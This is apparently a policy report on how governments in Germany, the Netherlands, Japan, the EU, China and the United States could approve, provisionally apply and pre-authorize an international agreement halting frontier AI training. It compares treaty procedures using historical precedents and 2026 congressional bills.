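Germany matters to a halt because it is the EU's largest member and the home of Zeiss, which makes the mirrors in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Article 59(2) of its constitution requires a federal law to approve any treaty that regulates the country's political relations or concerns a subject of federal legislation, according to a court ruling translated by GUARDINT, a research project on intelligence oversight. A halt agreement would do both, so it would need such a law.

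In Germany, the law approving a treaty follows the usual legislative procedure, according to the Federal Ministry of the Interior's *International Treaties*. The Bundestag, the directly elected chamber, decides by simple majority and cannot amend the treaty's text. For some subjects, the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, must also consent. If German law has to change, the Bundestag must also pass an implementing act. Neither chamber faces a deadline, so a majority in the Bundestag can stop a treaty by voting against it or by never holding a vote.

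The 2022 NATO protocols show how quickly Germany can approve a treaty. The approval bill, published in the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu den Protokollen zum Nordatlantikvertrag* (2022), is dated July 1, four days before the protocols were signed. On July 5, the Foreign Office wrote to the Bundestag to confirm that the governments had signed the draft unchanged. The Bundestag passed the bill on July 8. The Bundesrat's *Gesetz zu den Protokollen zum Nordatlantikvertrag* (2022) records that the Bundesrat decided the same day not to send the bill to the committee that settles disputes between the chambers.

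This was possible because the governing parties and the conservative opposition introduced the bill themselves. A bill from the German government normally goes first to the Bundesrat, which has six weeks to comment, but this one could go straight to the Bundestag. Supporters of a halt could do the same and prepare the approving law while negotiators were still settling the final wording. But the NATO bill was also very easy to approve. According to the bill, approval would impose no new costs or duties on business, which supporters of a halt bill could not promise.

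Opponents can also challenge approval in court. In March 2017 the Bundestag approved an agreement creating a European patent court. A lawyer challenged the approving law in the Federal Constitutional Court, and the president held back his signature while the judges considered the case. In February 2020 they struck down the law because the Bundestag had passed it without the two-thirds majority that this transfer of power required. The rule they applied covers agreements closely tied to the European Union, so it probably would not apply to a halt with China, but a three-year wait for a ruling could still do a great deal of damage.

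The German cases are fairly encouraging on activation. In 1983 the government agreed to let the United States station new nuclear missiles in West Germany without asking the Bundestag for a law, and the Federal Constitutional Court accepted this. Its *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 December 1984* (1984) explain that extending Article 59(2) beyond the acts it names would intrude on decisions that belong to the executive. A left-wing party later argued that NATO's 1999 strategy had changed the alliance enough to require new approval. The Federal Constitutional Court (2001) disagreed, holding that the government may develop an alliance without another law as long as it stays within the authority the Bundestag gave when it approved the original treaty.

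By this reasoning, a government could activate a halt if the approved text described the condition for it and the consequences, but it could not treat a much broader ban on research as a development of that text. Both rulings dealt with a military alliance, for which the German constitution has a special article, so a court might allow the government less latitude with an AI treaty.

### Silence as consent in the Netherlands

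The Netherlands would be unusually important in any halt for a country of 18 million people, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch constitution, as reproduced by the NUS Centre for International Law (2012), provides that treaties do not bind the kingdom without parliament's prior approval. According to the Council of Europe, the cabinet first decides whether to proceed and must also consult the Council of State, the government's legal adviser.

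Parliament can approve a treaty expressly, by passing a law in both chambers, or tacitly, by doing nothing. Under the tacit procedure, a treaty counts as approved 30 days after the government submits it, unless either chamber, or a fifth of the members of either, asks for express approval. So 30 of the 150 members of the lower house, or 15 of the 75 senators, can force a full debate. At least 15 senators would want to debate a treaty that restricted the country's most valuable company.

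In exceptional and compelling cases, the Dutch government can bind the country first and ask parliament for approval afterwards. If parliament refuses, the government must end the treaty as soon as it legally can. The statute on treaties also allows provisional application without prior approval, as the government told the United Nations in 2016. Agreements that only carry out a treaty parliament has already approved are exempt too, and this exemption should cover activating the halt.

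In the Netherlands, a treaty that conflicts with the constitution needs two-thirds of the votes cast in each chamber, and this rule might affect a halt agreement. The Dutch constitution protects the right to publish without prior permission, and the MIRI drafts prohibit publication of some AI research. The government could argue that punishing a publication afterwards is different from requiring permission beforehand, but opponents would have an obvious reason to demand the two-thirds vote. Without the publication ban, a Dutch government would probably need only simple majorities.

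The Netherlands might not need a treaty to do its part in a halt agreement. In January 2023, American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an unpublished understanding to limit exports of chip-making equipment to China. The Dutch government carried out its part by ministerial regulation, which took effect that September. Ministers could restrict ASML's exports this way again, but they would need new powers to inspect Dutch data centers or cap training inside the country.

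### Japan's lower house

Japan supplies machines and materials that most advanced chip factories depend on. Under its constitution, the cabinet concludes treaties but must obtain "prior or, depending on circumstances, subsequent" approval from the Diet, its parliament. Japanese governments nearly always seek approval beforehand. In an emergency, a cabinet could ratify a halt agreement first and seek approval afterwards, though Japanese scholars disagree about what happens to the treaty if the Diet then refuses.

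In Japan's Diet, the lower house has the final decision on treaties. If the upper house rejects a treaty that the lower house has approved, and a joint committee cannot reconcile them, the lower house's decision stands. If the upper house does nothing for 30 days, not counting recesses, the treaty is approved automatically. A majority in the lower house can therefore stop ratification at any time before that house votes, while the upper house can delay it by about a month.

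Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi relied on this rule in 1960 for a revised security treaty with the United States. Opposition members tried to prevent a vote by blocking the Speaker's way, and police carried them out. The lower house then approved the treaty around midnight on May 19 with only the governing party present. Enormous protests followed, and the upper house never voted. The treaty passed automatically a month later, as the rule provided, while crowds surrounded the Diet building. The political damage led Kishi to resign soon afterwards.

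Japan's 30-day rule covers the treaty but not the laws needed to enforce it. If the upper house rejects an ordinary bill, the lower house can override it only with a two-thirds vote. A Japanese government could ratify a halt agreement over the upper house's objections and then fail to pass the law restricting its companies. Supporters would be wise to pass the treaty and the law together.

Activating a standby agreement should be simple in Japan. Since 1974 the government has held that the Diet must approve treaties that require new laws or spending, or that are politically important enough to need ratification. Ministers can make other agreements themselves if they can carry them out under existing laws, budgets and approved treaties. If the Diet had already approved the standby agreement and its supporting laws, notice that the agreement's condition had been met would probably not need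 the Diet's approval.

### Who can sign for Europe?

Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out how the EU makes agreements. The Commission recommends negotiations, and the Council, made up of national ministers, authorizes them. The Council later decides whether to sign the agreement and whether to conclude it, which is the EU's equivalent of ratifying it. These decisions usually require a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. In some fields, including most foreign and security policy, every state has a veto.

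The European Parliament must consent to agreements that cover subjects on which it shares legislative power, and a halt on commercial training clearly would. It decides by a majority of the votes cast and has no deadline, although it can agree on one with the Council in an urgent case. It has refused consent before, as in July 2012, when it voted 478 to 39 to reject the anti-counterfeiting agreement that the Obama administration thought it could join without Congress. The agreement then failed in Europe.

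Whether the EU can join a halt without its members is a harder question. It can act alone where an agreement would affect rules it has already made. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that a model belongs in that group if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A cap on the same kind of training seems to fall within an area the EU already regulates. In September 2024 the EU signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in its own name, partly on this reasoning.

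But the Treaty on European Union also says that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State", and the AI Act exempts military and national security uses. The Council of Europe convention has a similar exemption, which made it easier for the EU to sign alone. France, which has nuclear weapons and a leading AI company in Mistral, would surely insist that the MIRI drafts' limits on military training require French consent.

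An agreement that covers both EU powers and member-state powers is called a mixed agreement. Besides the EU itself, each of the 27 member states normally ratifies it under national rules. Belgium's regional parliaments may also have to approve it, in which case any one of them could delay full participation.

European governments could avoid the need for national ratifications for most of a halt agreement by splitting it in two. After the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that parts of a trade agreement with Singapore needed the member states' approval, the EU moved investment protection into a separate agreement. The trade agreement then entered into force in November 2019 without national ratifications. The EU could likewise approve a cap on civilian training itself and leave military training to an agreement among states. The United States and China might not accept a cap that didn't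 cover European armies at first, although few of those armies are likely to train frontier models.

Once the EU had joined, activation could be fairly quick. When a body created by an international agreement is about to make a legally binding decision, Article 218 lets the Council set the EU's position after the Commission proposes one. The Parliament only has to be informed. That procedure would suit a halt council voting to activate a standby agreement, if the agreement gave the halt council that power.

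### China's Standing Committee

The National People's Congress, China's legislature, meets in full for a week or two each March. Between those meetings its Standing Committee, which has about 175 members, exercises most of its powers, including deciding whether to ratify treaties. The committee's decisions need a majority of all its members, present or not.

China's December 1990 law on making treaties sorts agreements by importance. Those that must go to the Standing Committee include political treaties, treaties that differ from Chinese law, and any treaty whose parties have agreed that it requires ratification. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve many others itself. A halt agreement would almost certainly go to the committee. The Foreign Ministry, usually with another ministry, would send it to the State Council, which would pass it to the committee.

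The Standing Committee normally meets every two months for several days, usually toward the end of the month. A treaty might therefore wait two months if it was signed just after a session, but it could pass within days if it was signed just before one and the paperwork was ready. The committee can also hold a special session. Laws usually go through up to three readings over several sessions, but the committee can approve a treaty in a single session.

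A majority of the committee could formally refuse, but in practice the Communist Party leadership decides before the members receive the text. Defeats are rare, though in April 1999 an amendment to the highway law fell one vote short of passing. The committee would be very unlikely to reject a halt that Xi had personally negotiated.

China can approve treaties quickly, but it doesn't always do so. It signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996, on the same day as the United States, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in October 1998, and has ratified neither. The leadership has not wanted to ratify them, and there is no opposition party blocking them. For the test ban, it has had little reason to ratify first while the US Senate refuses.

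The 1990 law applies the same procedure to amending or leaving a treaty as to making it. Repeating that procedure to change the text would be a small burden, since the Standing Committee meets every two months. The law does not appear to require another vote to activate a standby agreement that the committee has already approved.

### The procedures side by side

The table adds the four other governments whose approval might matter most. South Korea and Taiwan make advanced chips. Canada and Australia are close American partners, and both follow the British model of showing a treaty to Parliament without requiring its consent. A British minister defending the 21-day rule told a parliamentary committee that Canada also allows 21 days and that similar countries allow 15 to 20.

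| Government | Who can stop ratification? | Time limit | Urgent exception | Can approval come before activation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | A Commons majority, by objecting repeatedly | 21 sitting days, renewed after each Commons objection | Yes, a minister can skip the wait | Yes, the 2010 act exempts decisions under a treaty |
| Germany | A Bundestag majority, sometimes the Bundesrat, or the Constitutional Court | None | No special route, but both chambers can vote in one day | Probably, within the terms of the approving law |
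| Netherlands | A majority in either chamber | 30 days for tacit approval, none for a law | Yes, approval can follow | Yes |
| Japan | A lower house majority | 30 days for the upper house | Yes, approval can follow | Yes |
| European Union | A majority of the European Parliament or a large enough minority of states; any member state if the agreement is mixed | None unless agreed | An agreed time limit | Yes |
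| China | The Standing Committee formally, the party leadership in practice | None; sessions about every two months | Special session | Yes |
| South Korea | A National Assembly majority | None | No special route | Probably |
| Taiwan | A majority in the legislature | Government submits the treaty within 30 days of signature; none for the vote | No special route | Probably |
| Canada | The cabinet; Parliament can block only the laws needed to carry it out | 21 sitting days before the House of Commons | Yes, the government can ratify first | Yes |
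| Australia | The cabinet; Parliament can block only the laws needed to carry it out | 15 sitting days, or 20 for major treaties | Yes, the government can ratify first | Yes |

The last column applies when legislators have the finished text. None of these procedures was designed to approve a treaty before it is written. Germany came closest in 2022, when political parties introduced a bill to approve a text that governments were about to sign.

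### When governments lose

In a parliamentary system, the government holds office because a majority of the legislature supports it. The same majority votes on its treaties, and the majority's leaders usually control what the chamber debates. Members who defeat an important treaty may bring down their own government and lose their seats in the election that follows. Members can object in private before the cabinet signs, but by the time a treaty reaches the floor, the result is rarely in doubt. American senators can reject a president's treaty without putting his job or their own at immediate risk.

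The protection is weaker when several parties share power. France proposed a European army in 1950 and signed the treaty to create it in May 1952. Successive coalition governments were divided over the treaty and put off the vote. In August 1954 the National Assembly voted 319 to 264 to stop discussing it, which amounted to rejection. The treaty never took effect, even though West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had already approved it.

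A second chamber can be a separate obstacle, because a government may lack a majority there. The EU's trade agreement with Canada, signed in October 2016, passed the Dutch lower house in February 2020 by 72 votes to 69. The governing coalition was short of votes in the Senate, which did not approve the agreement until July 2022, by 40 to 35. In Britain, according to Goldsmith, the House of Lords has voted against a treaty only once, in January 2024, when it objected to an agreement on sending asylum seekers to Rwanda. The government still ratified the agreement three months later.

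Regional parliaments can also stop a treaty where the constitution gives them a say. In October 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region of about 3.6 million people, refused to let Belgium sign the same agreement with Canada, although all the other EU governments were ready. Belgium's leaders needed nearly two weeks of bargaining to get Wallonia's consent, and Canada's prime minister had to postpone his trip to the signing.

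Even a government with a solid majority may fail to get an agreement approved if the public is angry. Taiwan's governing party held the presidency and most seats in the legislature when Taiwan's negotiators signed an agreement with China on trade in services in June 2013. The following March, party leaders tried to cut short the review of the agreement. Students occupied the legislative chamber for more than three weeks, and the legislature never approved the agreement. A halt that bound Taiwan's chip industry to terms settled between Washington and Beijing could meet the same resistance.

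A majority can delay a treaty as easily as approve it. DW's *Germany ratifies NATO accession for Finland, Sweden* (2022) reports that when Germany approved the NATO protocols three days after signature, Turkey was already holding them up, demanding that Finland and Sweden extradite people it considered terrorists. Turkey's parliament did not approve Sweden's protocol until January 23, 2024, which was 567 days after signature. Hungary's parliament took another month, although its government had a two-thirds majority and had said it supported Sweden's membership.

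All 30 NATO members had to accept the protocols before Sweden could join, so Germany's quick approval did not let Sweden join any sooner. A halt agreement that required every signatory to ratify would also have to wait for the slowest one. If it required ratification only by the United States, China and a few chip-producing countries, most of the delays described here would not stop it from taking effect among the countries that had ratified.

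### Washington's pace and Beijing's

China could approve a signed halt agreement in days or weeks. The United States took 130 days over the 1972 missile freeze and 258 days just to get New START through the Senate. This difference in speed could make each government distrust the other's signature, for different reasons.

To Beijing, an American signature looks like a promise to seek approval, since the Senate might reject or reopen the agreement. Chinese officials might also suspect American negotiators of using Congress as an excuse to win concessions. According to Westminster Brief, several British peers openly want that advantage, arguing that it helps a negotiator to be able to tell the other side that a term "will not wash in Westminster".

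The interval would also matter in practice, because Beijing could order Chinese laboratories to stop on the day of signature, while an American president probably could not order American ones to stop until Congress had acted. At the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by more than half in 258 days. If only Chinese laboratories stopped during that time, China would be at a disadvantage while the Senate deliberated.

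American senators, by contrast, would worry that Chinese ratification reveals little about whether China means to comply, because the leadership can secure it with almost no difficulty. The Standing Committee could also approve withdrawal as quickly as it approved the treaty. But American critics would have little basis for complaining about that, since a US president can probably withdraw without a vote.

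The faster country takes little legal risk, because a treaty between two states generally binds neither until both have ratified it. Before that, a country that has signed has only a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. China could therefore approve the agreement and wait to ratify it. It would more likely postpone approval, to avoid the embarrassment of approving an amended text later.

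Russia's government said that Russia and the United States should ratify New START together. Its lower house waited for the US Senate to vote and gave final approval 34 days later, on January 25, 2011. The treaty entered into force on February 5. China and the United States also joined the Paris Agreement together, on September 3, 2016, 134 days after signing it. China's Standing Committee approved it that day. Obama could match China's timing only because he did not ask Congress to approve the agreement.

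The difference in speed is therefore more a reason for the two countries to coordinate than to distrust each other. China's fast procedure would not by itself bring a halt sooner, because Beijing has a strong incentive to wait for Washington. Approving a standby agreement early would let the slow American process run while both sides were still training, so China would lose much less by waiting for Congress. Each government would then be suspicious at activation instead, and would want proof that the other's laboratories had stopped before it kept its own idle.

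## Can a halt begin before every approval is complete?

If governments agree, they can start carrying out a treaty before it enters into force. This is called provisional application, and it could bring parts of a halt into effect on the day of signature. But it gives a government no new power over its own companies. During this period, a US president could carry out only the duties that existing law already permits, which probably don't include stopping a private training run.

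### What Article 25 allows

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets governments apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or the governments agree to it separately. The article leaves most of the details open. The International Law Commission, a group of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly, tried to fill them in with its *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), which is not binding but mostly describes existing law.

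Under the guide, governments can agree to provisional application in a second treaty, in a conference resolution, or by accepting one country's declaration. They also choose when it starts. The Kigali Amendment on refrigerants, for example, lets each country declare that it will apply any of the amendment's limits early, along with the reporting duties that go with them. A halt agreement could also let each government choose which provisions to apply early, so that it could start reporting its chips before it was able to cap training.

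Provisional application is legally binding. A government that breaches a duty it has agreed to apply early is responsible under international law and cannot use its domestic law as an excuse. In *Statement by the United States*, Townley (2016) told the General Assembly's legal committee that the United States accepts this, but that provisional application is easier to end than a treaty in force.

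Unless the governments have agreed otherwise, a country can end provisional application by telling the others that it does not intend to join the treaty. The guide sets no notice period. In March 2003 the Swiss parliament rejected an air traffic agreement with Germany that Switzerland had been applying provisionally, and provisional application ended the day the Swiss government notified Germany. But when another country abruptly ended the provisional application of a tax treaty after eleven years, Switzerland objected that good faith required at least six months' notice (in the United Nations' *Materials on the Provisional Application of Treaties* (2023)). China would probably want a notice period too, because it would not want to idle its training clusters under an arrangement that Washington could end overnight.

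Provisional application can also last too long. The Swiss government warned that governments tend to neglect ratification once a treaty works in practice. Swiss law therefore ends provisional application if the government has not sent the treaty to parliament within six months.

### Syria in 2013

On August 21, 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States threatened airstrikes, and on September 14 it agreed with Russia on a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons. That day Syria deposited its document joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention binds new members only after 30 days, so Syria declared that it would apply it provisionally until October 14.

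The Chemical Weapons Convention does not provide for a country to apply it before being formally bound, and its negotiators never discussed the possibility, according to the International Law Commission. No member objected when Syria did so, although the commission's guide calls for express acceptance. On September 27 the organization that runs the convention set a timetable for destroying Syria's chemical weapons, and the UN Security Council endorsed it the same day. Inspectors reached Damascus on October 1. Syrian workers began destroying equipment under their supervision on October 6, eight days before the convention formally bound Syria.

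Most of the work came later, with the declared stockpile of about 1,300 tons leaving Syria between January and June 2014. The government had not declared everything, and international investigators later found that it had used sarin again in 2017.

President Bashar al-Assad had already approved Syria's membership by decree, so no domestic approval remained. Provisional application only removed a 30-day international wait. The state owned the weapons, so Assad could open the sites to inspectors without needing power over a private company.

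### Conventional forces in Europe in 1992

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks, artillery, armored vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Twenty-two states signed it in Paris on November 19, 1990. A protocol signed with it put some provisions into effect immediately, including rules on exchanging information and a joint body to deal with disputes. The reductions and most inspections could not begin until the treaty entered into force.

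Then the Soviet Union broke up, and its successor states had to divide its share of the weapons and approve the treaty themselves. Some had not finished by summer 1992. On July 10, at a summit in Helsinki, the 29 governments involved agreed to apply the whole treaty provisionally for 120 days from July 17. Inspections and the 40-month period for destroying surplus weapons then began. The final ceilings did not apply until that period ended in November 1995. The remaining governments ratified in time, and the treaty formally entered into force on November 9, 1992, five days before the provisional arrangement would have expired.

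The US Senate had approved the treaty in November 1991, so the United States was waiting for other countries to approve it. In 1996, governments revised the limits on forces in the far north and south of the treaty area. They applied some of the changes provisionally from May 31, 1996, before the Senate had approved them. After an extension, provisional application was due to end on May 15, 1997. The Senate approved the changes by 100 votes to 0 on May 14.

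President Clinton had hoped to avoid sending the Senate any agreement adding new parties to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but senators used the deadline to win a resolution requiring him to certify that he would. A halt applied provisionally until a fixed date would give senators similar leverage. If it lapsed, the president would have to tell China that the United States was no longer bound, and might concede a great deal to prevent that.

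### The Yukos awards

Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, in December 1994 but never ratified it. The treaty required signatories to apply it provisionally, as far as this was consistent with their "constitution, laws or regulations". They could opt out when they signed, but Russia did not.

In the mid-2000s the Russian authorities broke up Yukos, then the country's largest private oil company. Its main shareholders took Russia to arbitration under the treaty. Russia argued that it had never ratified the treaty and that the arbitration clause was inconsistent with Russian law.

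In 2009 the arbitrators decided that because Russian law allowed provisional application in general, Russia had to apply the whole treaty provisionally, even if particular articles conflicted with its laws. In July 2014 they ordered Russia to pay the shareholders about $50 billion.

A Dutch court set the awards aside in 2016. It applied the exception to each treaty article separately and found that Russian law did not allow this kind of arbitration. An appeals court restored the awards in 2020, according to RBC's *Суд США отклонил жалобу России по делу ЮКОСа на $50 млрд*, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge in October 2025. Russia now owes more than $65 billion with interest, but the shareholders have recovered only about $1.9 million, mostly by selling vodka trademarks (The Moscow Times, *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln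 Dispute*, 2026).

The shareholders are still trying to collect the awards. On March 2, 2026, London's High Court ruled that they could pursue Russian state assets in Britain. Russia appealed, and on October 22 the Court of Appeal ordered it to put up nearly £1 million as security, citing a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost (Simson 2026, *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*). In the United States, the Supreme Court refused to hear Russia's case in January 2026, but the shareholders' attempt to enforce the awards there is still before the lower courts.

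Leaving did not help Russia either. It gave notice in August 2009 that it would not join the treaty, and provisional application ended that October. But for another 20 years, the treaty protects investments made before such a notice.

A halt agreement would expose a government to awards like these only if the agreement let companies take governments to arbitration. But American negotiators have good reason to avoid a similar dispute over the exception. Suppose the United States agreed to apply a halt early "to the extent consistent with domestic law". China could cite the Yukos arbitrators and argue that, because American law permits provisional application in general, the whole training cap already bound the United States. American lawyers would answer that the exception covered every article the president could not enforce. It would be much safer to list the articles that apply early, as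 the 1990 protocol did, and leave out the cap until Congress had acted.

### Why the United States still needs domestic authority

According to the United Nations collection, the American government told the General Assembly's legal committee in 2013 that it checks whether domestic law lets it carry out a provision before agreeing to apply that provision early. The government added that a country should be able to limit provisional application to what its law allows. The International Law Commission warns that provisional application is not "a means of bypassing domestic procedures".

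In practice, a president who wants to apply a treaty early needs authority from an existing statute or his own constitutional powers. This provisional application can shorten the wait for other countries to ratify, but not the wait for Congress to pass any new law the treaty needs.

The United States took part in a 1994 agreement on deep-sea mining for four years without Senate approval. The agreement revised the part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea that had led the United States to reject the convention. Bill Clinton's administration signed the agreement in July 1994 and applied it provisionally from November. Congress had passed a law in 1980 regulating American companies that explored the seabed, so the administration already had some domestic law to rely on. The agreement allowed provisional membership only until November 16, 1998. The Senate had not approved it by then, so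 American participation lapsed.

If Congress had already passed an ordinary law capping training, a president could likewise apply a halt agreement early while the Senate considered it.

### The European and Dutch rules

The Council can authorize provisional application of an agreement when it authorizes signature, under Article 218(5) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The European Parliament does not have to consent first, although the Council usually waits for its vote on major trade agreements. The Council did not wait in December 2020, when the EU and Britain signed their trade agreement the day before the old arrangements ended. The agreement applied provisionally from January 1, 2021, and the Parliament did not vote until late April.

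Provisional application could help most with a mixed agreement, because the EU can apply the parts within its own powers while the national procedures continue. It has applied most of its trade agreement with Canada this way since September 2017, less than a year after Wallonia held up the signing. A halt on civilian training might begin the same way, while any limits on national armies wait for the member states' approval.

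The Dutch government can apply a treaty provisionally without parliament's prior approval if "the interests of the Kingdom so require". It has to justify putting those interests ahead of parliament's right to approve treaties, and the Council of State checks its reasoning. A serious AI accident would be a strong justification. But according to the United Nations collection, Dutch law never allows provisional application of a treaty that conflicts with the constitution. If the MIRI drafts' ban on publishing some research conflicts with Dutch press freedom, the government would have to leave that ban out of any provisional application.

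Some governments are more reluctant to apply treaties provisionally. India told the General Assembly's legal committee in 2016 that provisional application conflicts with its rule that a treaty has no domestic effect until India accepts it through its internal procedures. In 2021 it described a narrower condition in some countries, under which national law must already conform to the treaty or be changed to match it.

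### Which parts of a halt could start at once?

The table shows how the American rule applies to the main duties in a halt like the one MIRI proposes, assuming Congress has passed no new AI law.

| Duty | What a president could probably do at once | What would have to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the government's own training runs | Order federal agencies and the armed forces to stop | A binding promise to limit militarily significant AI, which may need a treaty or statute |
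| Stop private training runs | Ask companies to stop, and use government contracts as leverage | An enforceable ban |
| Report the government's chips | Order agencies to count them and share the unclassified totals | Little, apart from secrecy rules |
| Report private companies' chips | Share public information and whatever companies volunteer | A general duty to report, and permission to give China confidential data |
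| Admit inspectors to government sites | Invite them, under security rules | Money for a lasting inspection program |
| Admit inspectors to private data centers | Arrange visits with the owners' consent | Power to enter when an owner refuses |
| Restrict chip exports | Tighten licensing under existing export law | New controls on sales within the United States |

The first row needs a qualification when the halt is part of a binding agreement. A president can order the Pentagon to stop training a model because he commands the armed forces. But if he promises China in a binding agreement that the Pentagon will stop, he may need a treaty or a new law, which section 2573(b) requires for militarily significant limits on armaments. He could avoid that requirement by giving the order without making the promise, but then China would have no legal claim if he reversed the order.

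Reporting chips could also conflict with the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' confidential business information without legal authority. The government might be able to collect some company data under the Defense Production Act, if Congress has renewed it, but an official who then sent Beijing a list of private computing clusters could still break the law. The first exchange of data might therefore have to be limited to government clusters and companies that had agreed to take part.

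The United States has had to treat government and private sites separately in a similar inspection system. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, and international inspectors were visiting American military sites within months. Congress did not pass the implementing legislation until October 1998, and inspections of private chemical companies began only in 2000. The convention was fully in force throughout that time, so a halt applied only provisionally would hardly get inspectors into private data centers any sooner.

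The EU could do somewhat more about reporting. Under the AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP of training, or when they know it will. The Commission can demand further information and restrict the sale of a dangerous model. But the MIRI cap is ten times lower, so the notices would not cover many of the runs the cap prohibits, and restricting sales does not stop a company from training. Dutch limits on exports of chip-making machines could also start early, but they would not affect chips already in use.

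China could probably apply nearly all of a halt from the day of signature, but would be unlikely to while American companies kept training. A more realistic first stage would cover duties both governments could perform equally well, such as reporting government clusters, opening a few state facilities to inspectors and announcing planned government training runs. That would let each side test the other's reporting before the cap applied, but most frontier training would continue, because private companies do it.

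## What would a US law pre-authorizing an AI halt say, and how much time would it save?

If Congress approved a complete halt text in advance, a president could probably bind the United States within about five days of a crisis. Passing a law after the crisis might take between two weeks and four months, and a treaty might take between seven weeks and eight months. But a promise of a quick vote on a finished text would save most of that time too, so certainty is a stronger reason for pre-authorization than speed.

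### The bills of 2026

Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley of California want the State Department to negotiate binding AI safeguards with China. IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China* lists the subjects as model testing, independent audits, transparency, incident reporting and verification, but not a training cap. Their bill would also set up a crisis hotline and authorize $100 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that works on testing AI models. The State and Commerce departments would have to update Congress every month. Trade promotion authority (TPA) combines this kind of consultation with a promise to vote, but the IANS article mentions only the consultation.

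A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas would go much further at home. They announced it on September 3, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and unveiled it on September 23. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would need a federal charter and have to open their systems, staff and facilities to regulators, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

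The Sanders and Casar bill would make it US policy to pursue international agreements, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the new department would work on these with the State Department. Neither the summary nor the sponsors' press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes how Congress would approve such an agreement. On these accounts, an agreement negotiated under either bill would still have to go through one of the usual approval routes.

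The Sanders-Casar bill would nevertheless give the government the power it would need over companies to carry out a halt. A president could use that power to support an agreement with China, much as an earlier administration used the Clean Air Act to join a convention on air pollution. But the bill's pause would begin without China and end when the department finished its rules, regardless of what Chinese laboratories were doing. Casar acknowledged to Roll Call that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. A standby law could address that objection by stopping American companies only when Chinese companies stopped too.

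These bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both houses pass them first. So does an earlier Sanders bill, which would block new data centers until Congress passed an AI safety law. The U.S. Senate (2026) sent that bill to its Commerce Committee in March. The sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills in January, and they could add an approval procedure then.

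### Three designs

Congress could promise a fast vote (design A), approve any agreement that meets stated conditions (design B), or approve a text attached to the law as an annex (design C). The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Clause | A: fast vote | B: conditions | C: annexed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the text | The president can change it until he submits it, and Congress cannot amend it | Any terms within the law's limits, such as a cap between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP | The cap can fall from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, and nothing else can change without a vote |
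| President's finding | The agreement serves the aims in the law | The agreement meets every condition | An event listed in the law has happened |
| Waiting period | Both houses vote within ten session days | 30 days for Congress to object, with a temporary training cap in the meantime | None, but the president reports to Congress within 48 hours |
| Expiry and renewal | The fast track lasts four years | The authority lasts two years, and so does any halt | The authority lasts two years, and the halt lasts two years from activation |
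| Reciprocity | China signs before Congress votes | China accepts the same cap and inspections | China activates on the same day |
| Enforcement powers | In the bill that approves the agreement | In the law, with a closed list of what the president may forbid | In the law, but inactive until activation |
| Funding | Congress votes it with the agreement | A reserve that opens when the agreement takes effect | A reserve that opens at activation |

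Design A follows TPA but removes most of the waiting. TPA's notice periods add up to about 210 days, far too long in a crisis. If the agreement's text already exists, the president can publish it and give notice long before the agreement is needed. The bill would then spend up to five session days in committee and five on the floor, with both houses working at once. At the House's usual pace, ten session days take about 24 calendar days, though party leaders could recall members and finish sooner. Because Congress would still vote on every agreement, it could safely leave this law in place for four years.

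Under design B, the conditions have to set most of the limits that the text sets in the other designs. A condition such as "reduces the danger from AI" would be far too loose. A better law would specify the range for the cap, require inspections on equal terms in both countries and exclude everything it did not list. The drafts by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) include a ban on publishing some research, which would then need a separate vote. The president would have to explain in writing how the agreement met each condition.

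Congress would probably want to review the agreement as well, and the basic wait in the Iran review law is 30 days. A wait that long would give laboratories another month to train. Design B avoids this by letting the president impose a temporary cap on American companies as soon as both governments sign. The United States would still wait 30 days before making a binding promise to China, and the temporary cap would end if Congress passed a resolution against the agreement and overrode any veto.

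Design C needs a text that governments have already signed. The example agreement that Scher and colleagues published in full could serve as a first draft, but negotiators would have to add rules on entry into force, activation and withdrawal. Withdrawal needs particular care because, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country generally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Senators would be very unlikely to approve a halt without an exit clause.

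### What counts as a crisis?

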